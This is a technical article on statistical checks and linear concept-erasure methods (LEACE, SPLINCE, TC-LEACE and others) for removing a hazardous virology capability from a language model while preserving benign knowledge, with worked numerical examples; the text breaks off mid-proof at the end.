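Hiramatsu and colleagues automatically pair each activation from an unsafe response with the most similar activation from a safe response in the same batch, then subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences splits the overall "unsafe" vector into parts. Some of those parts concerned refusing requests, and removing them from the vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. However, this method selects partners by their activations, which are the outcome of the regression used to estimate β. It therefore favours safe examples whose activations happen to resemble unsafe ones, which makes the differences too small along the direction being measured. Matching on the subject of the text, decided before anyone looks at the activations, avoids this.

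## Checking beforehand whether the two can be separated

Matching and regression both need hazardous and harmless texts on the same subject. If the data lacks either kind, or if the model represents both concepts along one direction, a better estimator will not help. An engineer can check the labels and activations for both problems before changing any weights.

### Overlap between the labels

The adjusted direction comes from Z′, the part of the hazard label that the retained labels cannot predict. If every virology text were hazardous and every other text harmless, Z′ would be zero for every text and the regression could not estimate a direction. So the engineer should first count the texts in each of the four combinations of Z and W. In the running example, the two smallest combinations have 50 texts each.

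An empty combination is easy to overlook because the regression still produces an estimate. Suppose we replace the 50 hazardous texts on other subjects with harmless ones. W now explains 82% of the variance of Z, and β comes entirely from comparing hazardous with harmless virology texts, which is the comparison we want. Datasets probably often lack hazardous texts on other subjects, since almost any text about weaponizing a pathogen is about virology.

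Having no harmless virology texts would be much worse. If the 50 in the example were hazardous instead, W would again explain 82% of the variance, but β would come entirely from texts on other subjects, so it would contain no information about how a weapons protocol differs from a vaccine paper.

Statisticians call this requirement overlap, or positivity. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that many analyses need a strict version, in which the probability of treatment stays between η and 1 − η at every value of the control variables, for some fixed η above zero. Here the treatment is the hazard label. The hazardous share is 90% in one stratum and 10% in the other, so strict overlap holds with η = 0.1.

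Adding retained concepts to the regression reduces omitted variable bias but makes overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of texts in the example. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that strict overlap limits how far the two groups' means can differ, averaged over the control variables, and that this limit tightens as variables are added. An engineer who adjusts for hundreds of subjects can have strict overlap only if hazardous and other texts are already nearly balanced on most of them.

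It is therefore better to adjust for a few concepts close to the hazard than for every labelled concept. *MANCE* (2026), which erases attributes from images of faces, ranks the 39 other attributes by their correlation with the target and reports results separately for the top five and bottom five. It describes the most correlated attributes as partial proxies for the target. For a pathogen hazard, virology and laboratory technique would be near the top of such a list, so they are the concepts to check first.

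### Variance inflation

In the running example the correlation between Z and W is 0.8, so W explains R² = 0.64 of the variance of Z. The variance inflation factor is

1 / (1 − R²) = 1 / 0.36 = 2.78

The sampling variance of an estimated slope is the variance of the residuals divided by n × Var(Z) × (1 − R²). Only the variation left in Z after partialling out W helps to estimate β, so the engineer needs 2.78 times as many texts as with uncorrelated labels to get the same precision. The factor grows quickly at higher correlations:

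| Correlation of Z and W | R² | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by | Texts per 1,000 where Z and W differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.78 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 5.26 | 2.3 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 50.3 | 7.1 | 5 |

The last column assumes that hazardous texts and virology texts each make up half of the texts, as in the example. At a correlation of 0.99, only five texts in a thousand belong to one group and not the other, so only those five can be used to tell hazard from virology.

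With several retained concepts, R² comes from regressing Z on all of them together. Dropping a concept that inflates the variance would shrink the standard errors, but it would also bring back the omitted variable bias, which standard errors do not measure.

A low factor is not enough to show that the two can be separated. In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, δ is close to its value in the running example, but the counts give an R² of only 0.29 and a factor of 1.4, because most patients with a collapsed lung have no tube. The weak point is the cell for images with a tube but no collapsed lung, which contains only 170 of the 19,237 images.

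### Concurvity

R² also misses nonlinear relations. Suppose the hazardous texts are exactly those that discuss both virology and aerosols, that half of all texts discuss each subject, and that the two subjects occur independently. Regressing Z on the two subject labels gives an R² of 2/3 and a variance inflation factor of 3, which seems tolerable, yet the product of the labels equals Z exactly. Each of the four strata is entirely hazardous or entirely harmless, so hazardous and harmless texts can't be compared within any stratum.

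This is an example of concurvity, the nonlinear counterpart of correlation between explanatory variables. In the additive model of Pfeuffer and colleagues, concurvity means that some function of the network's input X equals some function of the control variable W, so no amount of data can separate their contributions f(X) and g(W).

Short of that extreme, they bound the damage with the maximal correlation ρ, the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of W:

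mean squared error of f ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²) × mean squared error of the predictions

The errors on the right are measured against the true conditional average of the outcome, so they exclude its irreducible noise.

The proof is short. Let s and t be the root mean squared errors of f and g. The two errors can partly cancel in the prediction, but their correlation cannot be lower than −ρ. The prediction's mean squared error is therefore at least

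s² − 2ρst + t² = (1 − ρ²)s² + (t − ρs)²

which is at least (1 − ρ²)s². Dividing by 1 − ρ² gives the bound. As ρ approaches 1, a model with excellent predictions can have a very poor estimate of f.

Every function of a yes-or-no label is linear, so the maximal correlation between two such labels, Z and W, is the absolute value of their ordinary correlation. The factor is again 2.78 in the running example. If we replace one label with the activations, ρ is probably close to 1, which is why we recommended in the previous section regressing the activations on the labels rather than the reverse.

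Pfeuffer and colleagues distinguish this from empirical concurvity, which occurs when a model is flexible enough to reproduce the effect of W on the training examples, even if X and W are independent. More data can eliminate empirical concurvity. Until more data is available, their method of refitting only the last layer can help by limiting the model's flexibility, as can a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients.

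An engineer can check for concurvity among the labels by training a flexible classifier, such as a set of decision trees, to predict Z from the retained labels alone. Overlap fails wherever the classifier's predicted probabilities on new texts are close to 0 or 1.

### The span condition

Even with balanced labels, the model might represent both concepts along the same direction, and a linear eraser then couldn't separate them. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give a condition under which a linear eraser can delete the activations' covariance with the hazardous concept, Cov(X, Z), and leave their covariance with the benign one, Cov(X, W), unchanged. The condition is that, after the activations are whitened (rescaled so that every direction has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated), the subspaces that the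 two covariances span share only the zero vector.

When both labels are yes-or-no, each covariance is a single vector, and the condition is that neither is a multiple of the other, because a linear map that sends a vector to zero also sends all its multiples to zero. With several retained concepts, Cov(X, Z) must lie outside the span of their covariances.

For activations of the form Wu + Zv + noise, the two covariances are multiples of

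v + δu and u + δ′v

where δ is the difference in the share of virology texts between hazardous and other texts, and δ′ is the difference in the hazardous share between virology and other texts. These two vectors are parallel only if u and v are parallel or if δδ′ = 1. The product δδ′ equals R². So the condition can fail for two quite different reasons. If the labels are too correlated, the engineer can collect other texts. If the displacements u and v are parallel, different texts will not help.

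As the labels become more correlated, both vectors approach u + v. Holstege and colleagues expected this alignment. They varied the correlation between gender and profession in a set of professional biographies, removing gender while keeping the ability to recognize professors. As the correlation rose, erasers that ignored profession removed more of its covariance.

### Degrees of separability

Two estimated covariances with thousands of entries are almost never exactly parallel, because sampling noise alone makes their directions differ. It is more useful to measure how close to parallel they are. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) derives the loss from keeping one direction and deleting another as a function of the angle between them.

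Let b be a benign vector and h a hazardous one, both of length 1, with cosine c between them. Suppose a linear map leaves b unchanged and sends h to zero. The vector b − ch has length √(1 − c²), and the map sends it to b, which has length 1. The map must therefore stretch some vector by at least

1 / √(1 − c²)

Anything else that lies along b − ch, including noise and unrelated concepts, is also stretched. The usual alternative, removing h by orthogonal projection, stretches nothing but leaves only 1 − c² of the squared length of b.

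In the running example, the raw vectors (0.8, 1) and (1, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.976, so the map must stretch some vector to at least 4.6 times its length. Another of Samanta and colleagues' results implies that a map that stretches nothing and deletes the hazardous vector completely must change the benign one by at least 78% of its length. Angles depend on the units of the activations, so it is better to compare the vectors after whitening. With noise of variance 0.25, the whitened cosine is 0.944 and the minimum stretch is 3.0. This minimum rises to 5.9 when the labels have a correlation of 0.9, to 12 at 0.95 and to 58 at 0.99.

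All of the entanglement in this example comes from the labels. The adjusted displacements u and v are perpendicular, so a map can delete v and keep u without stretching anything. Engineers should calculate the angle between the adjusted displacements as well as the angle between the raw vectors. If the adjusted displacements are also nearly parallel, the model itself represents the hazard as almost the same thing as more virology.

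Samanta and colleagues show the extreme case in small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers. They placed two features in exactly opposite directions. Deleting one reduced its detection to chance, but the average squared error on the other more than doubled, from 0.020 to 0.046. Deleting it with LEACE instead did nearly the same damage. When the networks learned their own directions, nearly opposite pairs appeared in 5% of runs where the two features occurred independently, and in 48% of runs where they were most strongly discouraged from occurring together.

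### Evidence that overlap predicts damage

The calculations above concern one linear map, but real edits often change many weights. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether entanglement also matters for such edits. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text. For between 0% and 100% of the training steps, depending on the model, they used a procedure meant to separate biology from everything else. Then they applied three unlearning methods to each model.

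When the models forgot the same amount of biology, the most separated ones lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one under two of the unlearning methods. Under the third, they lost about three-quarters as much, and the error bars overlapped. The special training may have changed other properties of the models, but the data and unlearning methods were the same, so this is good evidence that entanglement causes damage to other knowledge.

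The study measured entanglement in three ways, each comparing the model's activations on biology texts with its activations on other texts. An engineer can compute any of these measures before an edit, but their values are not comparable between pairs of subjects, so they are more useful for choosing between versions of a model than for setting a universal cut-off.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of a concept's region in activation space that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. The paper estimates this share by counting how many of the concept's activations lie within a typical distance of a neighbouring concept's. In an image generator, the estimate was 0.89 for dogs, whose neighbours include puppies and labradors, and 0.27 for castles.

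They also prove that the average damage to other concepts is at least proportional to this overlap, and that any overlap makes perfect erasure with perfect preservation impossible. The proof assumes that a successful edit must move every activation in the target's region, including those it shares with a neighbour. Consistent with this, none of the thirteen methods tested achieved both strong erasure and strong preservation. Under one of the most thorough methods, the score for preserving neighbours was 32 for castles but 2 for dogs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for partial erasure methods, with correlations above 0.7 between how separable concepts are and how precisely the methods erase them.

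Counting unused dimensions is a less reliable check. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) identifies the directions that account for most of the activity on benign dual-use queries and allows edits only in the remaining ones. This seemed to leave plenty of room for edits. With 500 queries, protecting 95% of the benign activity left 73% of the dimensions free on average, and protecting 99% left 41%.

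But the free dimensions apparently did not contain the hazardous knowledge. In three of the four models, accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell by about two percentage points or less when the method protected 95% of the activity. In the fourth, gradient-based training within the free dimensions reduced accuracy on those questions from 38% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but MMLU accuracy also fell from 52% to 32%. Protecting 99% of the activity raised MMLU accuracy to 43%, but it also raised accuracy on the hazardous questions to 33%. The number of free dimensions therefore cannot be used to tell whether editing them can remove the hazard.

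### Global and conditional guardedness are incompatible

Even if every check so far succeeds, there is a limit that neither more data nor a better eraser can overcome. He and colleagues proved it in November 2026:

*If Z and W are associated and the edited activations keep a linear signal for W, they cannot be guarded against Z both globally and within every stratum.*

To prove it, suppose that the edited activations are guarded within every stratum. Take any linear score of them. Its mean is then g₁ on virology texts and g₀ on other texts, whether or not they are hazardous. If π₁ is the share of hazardous texts that are about virology and π₀ the share of other texts that are, the score's mean is

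g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀) on hazardous texts

g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀) on other texts

Global guardedness requires the difference, (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀), to be zero. Z and W are associated, so π₁ − π₀ is not zero, and g₁ must equal g₀. This holds for every linear score, so no linear signal for virology remains.

An edit must give up one of three things: the linear signal for virology, guardedness within strata, or global guardedness. If it keeps the virology signal and global guardedness, some linear classifier can still tell hazardous from harmless texts within at least one stratum. This is a poor result for capability removal, because the edit was supposed to remove the difference between dangerous and ordinary virology.

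Global guardedness also makes virology harder to detect from a score. If virology raises the score by g regardless of the hazard label, guardedness must lower the score of hazardous texts by δg, as shown earlier. A hazardous virology text then scores only (1 − δ)g above a harmless text on another subject. In the running example, this is a fifth of the original gap.

He and colleagues use this to estimate, before erasing anything, how much accuracy would be lost. Suppose a linear score ranks a virology text above a non-virology text 90% of the time when both have the same hazard label. If the scores are normally distributed, then after erasure it will rank a hazardous virology text above a harmless text on another subject only 60% of the time. Such pairs make up 81% of all comparisons in the running example, so overall ranking accuracy falls from 90% to about 66%.

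Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, the estimates of this loss were off by about 0.003 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For the chest X-rays, the estimate was 0.146 and the actual loss was 0.128. These figures are for linear classifiers, but a small nonlinear network lost 0.021 in total on the X-rays, so the estimate may overstate the damage to a language model, whose later layers are nonlinear.

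Conditional guardedness does not protect against imputation, or guessing Z from W. In the running example, ranking texts by W alone places a hazardous text above a harmless one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. That could be serious for a hospital that wants to hide its patients' treatment history, but it matters much less here, because knowing that a text is about virology, and therefore more likely to be hazardous, does not help anyone build a weapon. Conditional guardedness is usually the better target for removing a capability, provided that W contains only knowledge the developer is willing to leave in the model.

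Balancing the texts first does not avoid the choice. If virology is equally common among hazardous and harmless texts, Z and W are not associated and the theorem does not apply. But guardedness on the balanced collection does not guarantee guardedness on the original one, where the labels are still correlated. If the hazard has the same displacement in both strata, global erasure on balanced texts amounts to choosing conditional guardedness.

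Researchers in fair classification have long known a similar result. Suppose a bank is deciding which loan applicants to approve, and 80% of applicants in one group would repay but only 40% in another. Independence requires the bank's decisions to be unrelated to group membership, so it must approve the same share of both groups. Separation requires the decisions to be unrelated to group membership among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not. A perfect predictor satisfies separation but not independence, because it approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other. If repayment rates differ, no informative prediction can satisfy both criteria. Global guardedness is the linear version of independence and conditional guardedness is the linear version of separation, with Z as the group and W as repayment.

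This older result does not depend on linearity, so the conflict also applies to nonlinear erasers. If an eraser makes the activations independent of Z, any score that still carries information about W must depend on Z within some stratum. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the conditions under which all information about a concept can be erased, and an upper bound on how much other information can survive.

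### How many texts are enough

An eraser's guarantee holds exactly only on the texts used to fit it. On new texts, the error in the estimated direction leaves part of the hazard's signal behind. He and colleagues estimate its size in units where activations vary around their class mean with variance 1 in every direction. If the original signal is strong compared with the estimation error, the squared distance that remains between the hazardous and other means is about

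(d − 1) / (n × p(1 − p))

where d is the number of entries in an activation, n the number of texts and p the hazardous share. A stronger original signal does not change this residual, because it comes entirely from estimation error.

Suppose activations have 4,096 entries and half the texts are hazardous. With 1,000 texts the formula gives 16, which is probably larger than the original signal, so the estimated direction is mostly noise. With 100,000 texts it gives 0.16. A linear classifier that knew the exact direction of this residual would rank a hazardous text above a harmless one about 61% of the time. With a million texts, that would fall to 54%. A real attacker would do worse because they would have to estimate the direction too.

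Conditional erasure needs more data because it estimates a direction in each stratum. In the running example, the virology stratum contains half the texts, 90% of which are hazardous, so reaching the same residual takes 5.6 times as many texts in total. Tokens from one document are not independent examples, so n should be closer to the number of documents than the number of tokens.

He and colleagues required at least 50 examples in each combination of Z and W to fit an eraser. For the face images, they also required at least 100 examples per combination in each test set, which excluded 15 of 100 planned attribute pairs. Meeting these minimums does not make the guarantee reliable. One stratum of the X-ray data had only about 100 images with a tube, too few to estimate a direction with 768 entries accurately. After conditional erasure, a linear classifier could still rank tube images above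 others in that stratum with an accuracy of 0.65. When the researchers fitted the eraser on the same images they released, the figure fell to 0.50, so nearly all of the remaining signal was due to sampling error.

A practical way to check whether there are enough documents is to estimate the adjusted displacements separately on each half of them. If the two estimates of the hazardous displacement point in clearly different directions, there are too few documents to proceed.

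### From the checks to a decision

The right cut-offs depend on how much benign ability the developer can accept losing. Statisticians often treat a variance inflation factor above 10 as a warning, but enough texts in every combination can make up for a high factor. Nearly parallel displacements are harder to deal with, because they are a property of the trained model. Wybitul and colleagues' experiment suggests that changing how the model is trained can help.

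In the table, "well filled" means that the two halves of the data give similar displacements.

| What the checks show | Decision |
|---|---|
| The labels are almost uncorrelated, every combination is well filled, the adjusted displacements are far from parallel, and the hazard has a similar displacement in each stratum | Proceed |
| The labels are correlated, but every combination is well filled and the adjusted displacements are far from parallel | Proceed with conditional erasure |
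| There are no hazardous texts outside the retained subject, but many hazardous and harmless texts within it, and the adjusted displacements are far from parallel | Proceed with conditional erasure, within that subject only |
| There are few or no harmless texts on the retained subject | Do not separate after training, unless new texts can fill the gap |
| The retained labels together determine the hazard label | Do not separate after training, unless new texts or a different choice of retained concepts restores overlap |
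| The adjusted displacements are nearly parallel, even with balanced texts | Do not separate after training |
| Hazardous and harmless texts have the same mean activation within each stratum, but a nonlinear classifier can tell them apart | Do not separate after training with a linear edit |

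## Choosing a linear eraser

If the checks allow an edit, the engineer has to choose the map that performs it. A linear eraser keeps the mean activation m in place and multiplies each activation's deviation from it by a matrix P:

r(X) = m + P(X − m)

After the edit, the covariance with the hazard label is P × Cov(X, Z), so the eraser achieves global linear guardedness exactly when P sends Cov(X, Z) to zero. This condition determines what P must delete (its kernel) but not which vectors can remain (its range). The range is perpendicular to the kernel in an orthogonal projection and at some other angle in an oblique one.

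In the running example, virology adds u = (1, 0) to the activation and the hazard adds v = (0, 1). The labels have a correlation of 0.8, and each entry carries noise with variance 0.25. The raw hazardous vector is h = (0.8, 1), the raw benign vector is b = (1, 0.8), and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5). Each of the five erasers below subtracts a fixed vector from the activation, multiplied by a score that varies from text to text.

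### Earlier methods

The first attempts trained a network against an adversary optimized to recover the concept. A newly trained adversary could often still recover it afterwards, so researchers turned to linear methods. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020) trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the direction of its weights, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. RLACE (2022) trains a linear predictor to recover the concept while optimizing a projection of limited rank to prevent recovery. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) calls these two methods predictive erasure, in contrast to covariance-based erasers such as LEACE and SPLINCE.

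INLP deletes readouts, which can put weight on dimensions that contain no trace of the concept, so it can remove more dimensions than necessary. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased the part of speech of each word (18 tags, such as noun and verb) from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

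The two methods also led to different conclusions about the model. Erasing with INLP did the most damage to BERT's predictions at layer 6, and erasing with LEACE did the most at layer 11. When an edit removes hundreds of dimensions, it is hard to attribute the damage to the loss of the concept. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) make the same objection to INLP in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and propose mean projection or LEACE instead.

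### Mean projection

Mean projection subtracts each activation's component along the raw hazardous vector:

r(X) = X − h × hᵀ(X − m) / hᵀh

Here hᵀ(X − m) is the sum of the products of matching entries in h and X − m. The only constraint is that hazardous and other texts end up with equal means. The engineer needs hazard labels only while fitting. Spectral attribute removal (SAL, 2023) extends the method to labels with several classes by projecting away the main directions of Cov(X, Z). For a yes-or-no label, the two methods are identical.

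In the example, the eraser leaves only the part of an activation that lies along the unit vector (0.78, −0.62), which is perpendicular to (0.8, 1). Virology now moves an activation by 0.78 along this line, and the hazard moves it by −0.62. This is the cancellation described earlier (0.8 × 0.78 = 0.62), which global guardedness requires when the labels are correlated. Any linear eraser P that deletes h has this effect, because h = 0.8u + v and Ph = 0 together imply Pv = −0.8Pu.

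Mean projection is a reasonable first attempt when texts are scarce, because it doesn't require estimating Σ. It also never lengthens a deviation from the mean, which helps when editing many layers in sequence. But what it preserves depends on the units of the activations, a flaw it shares with the geometric fix described earlier.

### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) imposes the same constraint and chooses the range so that the activations move as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance between X and r(X). For a yes-or-no label the formula is

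r(X) = X − h × hᵀΣ⁻¹(X − m) / hᵀΣ⁻¹h

LEACE subtracts along the same vector as mean projection but uses a different score. The score's weights, Σ⁻¹h, are the least-squares readout of Z, up to scale. Its score therefore uses the reading direction, while it subtracts along the writing direction of the short regression.

The proof that this is the smallest possible edit uses least squares. Let Ẑ be the best linear prediction of Z from X. The prediction error Z − Ẑ is uncorrelated with every entry of X, so a linear score of X is uncorrelated with Z exactly when it is uncorrelated with Ẑ. For each entry of X, the closest linear score that is uncorrelated with Ẑ is the residual from regressing that entry on Ẑ. Together these residuals give the formula above, so LEACE replaces the activation with its residual after a regression on the best linear prediction of the hazard label.

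Each entry can be solved for separately, so weighting some entries more in the distance would not change the solution. *LEACE* proves that the same map is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product. Unlike mean projection, this map does not depend on the choice of units.

The paper gives an example of why an oblique projection can do better than an orthogonal one. Let the first entry of X be +1 or −1 at random, let Z be +1 or −1 independently, and let the second entry of X be the sum of the first entry and Z. Only the second entry carries information about Z. The best orthogonal projection sets it to zero, which moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 2. The oblique projection replaces it with a copy of the first entry, which removes Z just as completely but reduces the mean squared distance to 1.

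In our example, the LEACE matrix has rows (0.68, −0.544) and (−0.4, 0.32). It maps h = (0.8, 1) to zero, since 0.68 × 0.8 − 0.544 = 0 and −0.4 × 0.8 + 0.32 = 0. Its columns are the new displacements, (0.68, −0.4) for virology and (−0.544, 0.32) for the hazard. The second must be −0.8 times the first for h to map to zero. The mean squared change is 0.689, against 0.695 for mean projection. The difference is small because h lies close to the direction in which these activations vary most, where the two methods nearly coincide.

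Neither method preserves much of the difference between virology texts and others. Before the edit, the means of the two groups differed by (1, 0.8). After LEACE, they differ by (0.24, −0.14), a vector that is 22% as long and has the opposite sign in its second entry.

LEACE requires hazard labels to fit but not to apply. Estimating Σ requires no labels, and an error in Σ only makes the edit larger than necessary. The guarantee on the fitting data still holds, because the formula maps h to zero whatever matrix is used for Σ. With squared error as the loss, LEACE also works for a graded label, such as a severity score from 0 to 10.

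*LEACE* tested its method on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance by removing one dimension from BERT's last layer. RLACE came close to this result but INLP did not, and LEACE was about a hundred times faster. The erasure lowered a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The paper also compared how often the classifier recognized women and men of the same profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158. Global guardedness does not control this gap, because it is measured within each stratum, here a profession.

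LEACE is the right choice if the aim is to stop linear classifiers from predicting the hazard label, or if the hazard is almost uncorrelated with everything worth keeping. When the hazard and benign labels are strongly correlated, LEACE removes much of the benign signal and still leaves a difference between hazardous and harmless virology.

### Oracle LEACE

If the hazard label of every text is known while the model runs, the guess Ẑ is unnecessary. Oracle LEACE regresses the activation on Z itself and keeps the residual, shifted so that the mean stays the same:

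r(X, Z) = X − Cov(X, Z) × Var(Z)⁻¹ × (Z − p)

where p is the hazardous share. For a yes-or-no label, EleutherAI shows that this simplifies to X − h(Z − p). With equally many hazardous and other texts, the eraser subtracts h/2 from every hazardous activation and adds h/2 to every other one, so the two groups meet in the middle.

The oracle eraser, which uses the label Z, makes the smallest edit, linear or not, that gives zero covariance with Z. In the example, its mean squared change is 0.41, or 60% of LEACE's. That percentage is the share of Z's variance that the best linear prediction from the activations captures. The worse the activations predict the label, the more LEACE must change them compared with the oracle.

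Substituting the example's activations gives

X − h(Z − 0.5) = (W − 0.8Z)u + noise + a constant

The second entry, which held the hazard, now contains only noise. But hazardous texts average 0.8 lower than harmless ones along the virology axis, both among virology texts and among the other texts. This gap of −0.8 is the omitted variable bias with its sign reversed, because oracle LEACE subtracts the short slope instead of β.

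Someone who also knows W at run time can avoid this by subtracting v × Z′, where Z′ is the hazard label with virology partialled out. Hazardous and harmless virology texts then have the same mean, virology keeps its full difference of (1, 0.8), and the mean squared change is only 0.09.

Oracle LEACE needs a label for every input, which rules out most deployments. Users' questions don't come labelled as hazardous or benign, and a developer who could detect every hazardous question could have the model refuse to answer them. EleutherAI suggests using oracle LEACE to study a frozen model on texts that are already labelled. It advises against training a new network on the edited activations, which can make the concept easier to extract.

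### SPLINCE

In SPLINCE, Holstege and colleagues add a second constraint, that the benign covariance stays unchanged:

P × Cov(X, Z) = 0 and P × Cov(X, W) = Cov(X, W)

SPLINCE stands for Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation, and was called SPLICE in the first version of the paper. It makes the smallest edit of all maps that satisfy both constraints, and it exists whenever the span condition from the previous section holds. The map whitens the activations, projects them along the hazardous covariance onto a range that contains the benign covariance, and then reverses the whitening.

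For two yes-or-no labels we can write SPLINCE in the same form as the other erasers:

r(X) = X − h × qᵀ(X − m), with q proportional to Σ⁻¹(h − kb) and scaled so that qᵀh = 1

where k = hᵀΣ⁻¹b / bᵀΣ⁻¹b. This score is LEACE's hazard score with the matching virology score partialled out. Since it is uncorrelated with virology, subtracting it cannot change Cov(X, W). But SPLINCE still multiplies the score by h, the raw hazardous vector, so it adjusts only the reading side for virology.

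In the example, the score's weights are (−0.8, 1)/0.36, which are proportional to those of the hazard score that earlier looked suitable for a monitor. The matrix has rows (1, −0.8)/0.36 and (0.8, −0.64)/0.36. It sends (0.8, 1) to zero and (1, 0.8) to itself, as required.

Dividing by 0.36 greatly enlarges the displacements and the noise. Virology's displacement u becomes (2.78, 2.22), where 2.78 is the variance inflation factor. The hazard's displacement becomes (−2.22, −1.78), nearly three times as long as before. The standard deviation of the noise along the remaining line rises from 0.5 to 2.28. The total variance of the activations rises from 1.0 to 6.3, and the mean squared change is 6.33, about nine times that of LEACE. If the labels had a correlation of 0.95 instead, the first entry of virology's displacement would grow about tenfold.

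SPLINCE preserves the average difference between virology texts and others, but it can still move individual texts a long way. Most virology texts in the collection are hazardous, and after the edit, hazard and virology shift activations strongly in opposite directions, so the two shifts nearly cancel in the average. A harmless virology text has only the virology shift, so its mean activation moves from (1, 0) to (3.0, 2.5). A later layer that detected the hazard from the second entry would therefore treat vaccine papers, which the edit is meant to protect, as more hazardous than any text before the edit.

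Fitting SPLINCE requires labels for both concepts, but no single text needs both labels, because the two covariances can be estimated from separate samples of the same collection. SPLINCE is suitable when the model is frozen, global guardedness is required, and the labels are only moderately correlated. Because it keeps a linear signal for W by design, the incompatibility theorem implies that it cannot also remove the hazard signal within strata.

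### TC-LEACE

He and colleagues change the target instead. Their task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, deletes the covariance between the activations and the hazard label within each stratum, and places no constraint on the overall covariance. Let c₁ be Cov(X, Z) among the virology texts and c₀ the same covariance among the others, and let C be the matrix with these two columns. Then

r(X) = X − C(CᵀΣ⁻¹C)⁻¹CᵀΣ⁻¹(X − m)

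If the hazard moves the activations in the same direction in both strata, the columns are parallel and C needs only one of them. Otherwise, the map deletes two directions. The formula is LEACE applied to two artificial labels, one per stratum. Each label equals Z minus the stratum's hazardous share inside its stratum and zero outside it. TC-LEACE is therefore the smallest linear edit that achieves conditional guardedness on the fitting data.

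In the example, both columns are multiples of v = (0, 1), the regression-adjusted direction. The matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 0), keeps the first entry and replaces the second with its least-squares prediction from the first, which has slope 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After the edit, hazardous and harmless virology texts both average (1, 0.7), and the remaining texts average (0, 0.3) whether or not they are hazardous, so the hazard's displacement is zero.

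Hazardous texts as a group still differ from the others by (0.8, 0.32), because more of them are about virology. He and colleagues prove that in general the remaining covariance is

Cov(r(X), Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × Cov(r(X), W)

where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the hazardous shares of virology texts and of other texts. This is exactly the covariance we would expect if the activations revealed nothing about the hazard beyond what virology reveals. In the example it is 0.8 × (0.25, 0.1) = (0.2, 0.08).

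In a frozen model, the factor 0.4 may make a later layer respond to all virology texts as if they were somewhat hazardous, because the second entry used to signal the hazard and is now higher for every virology text than for other texts. Deleting (0, 1) by orthogonal projection avoids this by holding the second entry constant. That edit is a little larger (0.5 instead of 0.42) and gives the same guarantee within strata. Testing is needed to determine which edit does less harm to a particular model.

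Fitting TC-LEACE requires texts that have both labels, with enough texts for each combination of label values. At run time, the same map applies to every activation, so no labels are needed. An earlier method fitted a separate LEACE map for each class of W, so it had to predict W before choosing a map.

TC-LEACE is usually the best of the five erasers for removing a capability that is strongly correlated with a benign one, because it is designed to achieve conditional guardedness. When the labels are nearly uncorrelated, it may delete two directions where LEACE deletes one, and it did slightly more damage than LEACE on weakly associated pairs of facial attributes.

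### The worked example compared

The last column gives the mean squared distance that each edit moves the activations.

| Eraser | Vector subtracted | Weights of the score | Virology's displacement afterwards | Hazard's displacement afterwards | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | (0.8, 1) | (0.49, 0.61) | (0.61, −0.49) | (−0.49, 0.39) | 0.695 |
| LEACE | (0.8, 1) | (0.40, 0.68) | (0.68, −0.40) | (−0.54, 0.32) | 0.689 |
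| Oracle LEACE | (0.8, 1) | the label, Z − 0.5 | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0) | 0.41 |
| SPLINCE | (0.8, 1) | (−2.22, 2.78) | (2.78, 2.22) | (−2.22, −1.78) | 6.33 |
| TC-LEACE | (0, 1) | (−0.40, 1) | (1, 0.40) | (0, 0) | 0.42 |

Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE leave the same signals relative to the noise, although their results look very different in this table. Mean projection leaves a virology displacement of length 0.78 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the same line, while SPLINCE leaves 3.56 and 2.28. The ratio of displacement to noise is 1.56 for both, as it is for LEACE. For the hazard within a stratum, the ratio is 1.25 under all three. Both ratios were 2 before the edit. TC-LEACE keeps the ratio for virology at 2 and reduces the ratio for the hazard to zero.

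### Erasers with the same kernel

This agreement follows from a theorem by Holstege and colleagues. If two projections have the same kernel, a new linear model fitted to the edited activations without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either projection. The theorem assumes that the loss has a single best solution, as is usual in linear and logistic regression.

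To see why, let A and B be projections with the same kernel. For any activation x, the difference x − Bx lies in the kernel of B, because applying B to it gives Bx − Bx = 0. It therefore lies in the kernel of A as well, so A(x − Bx) = 0, or

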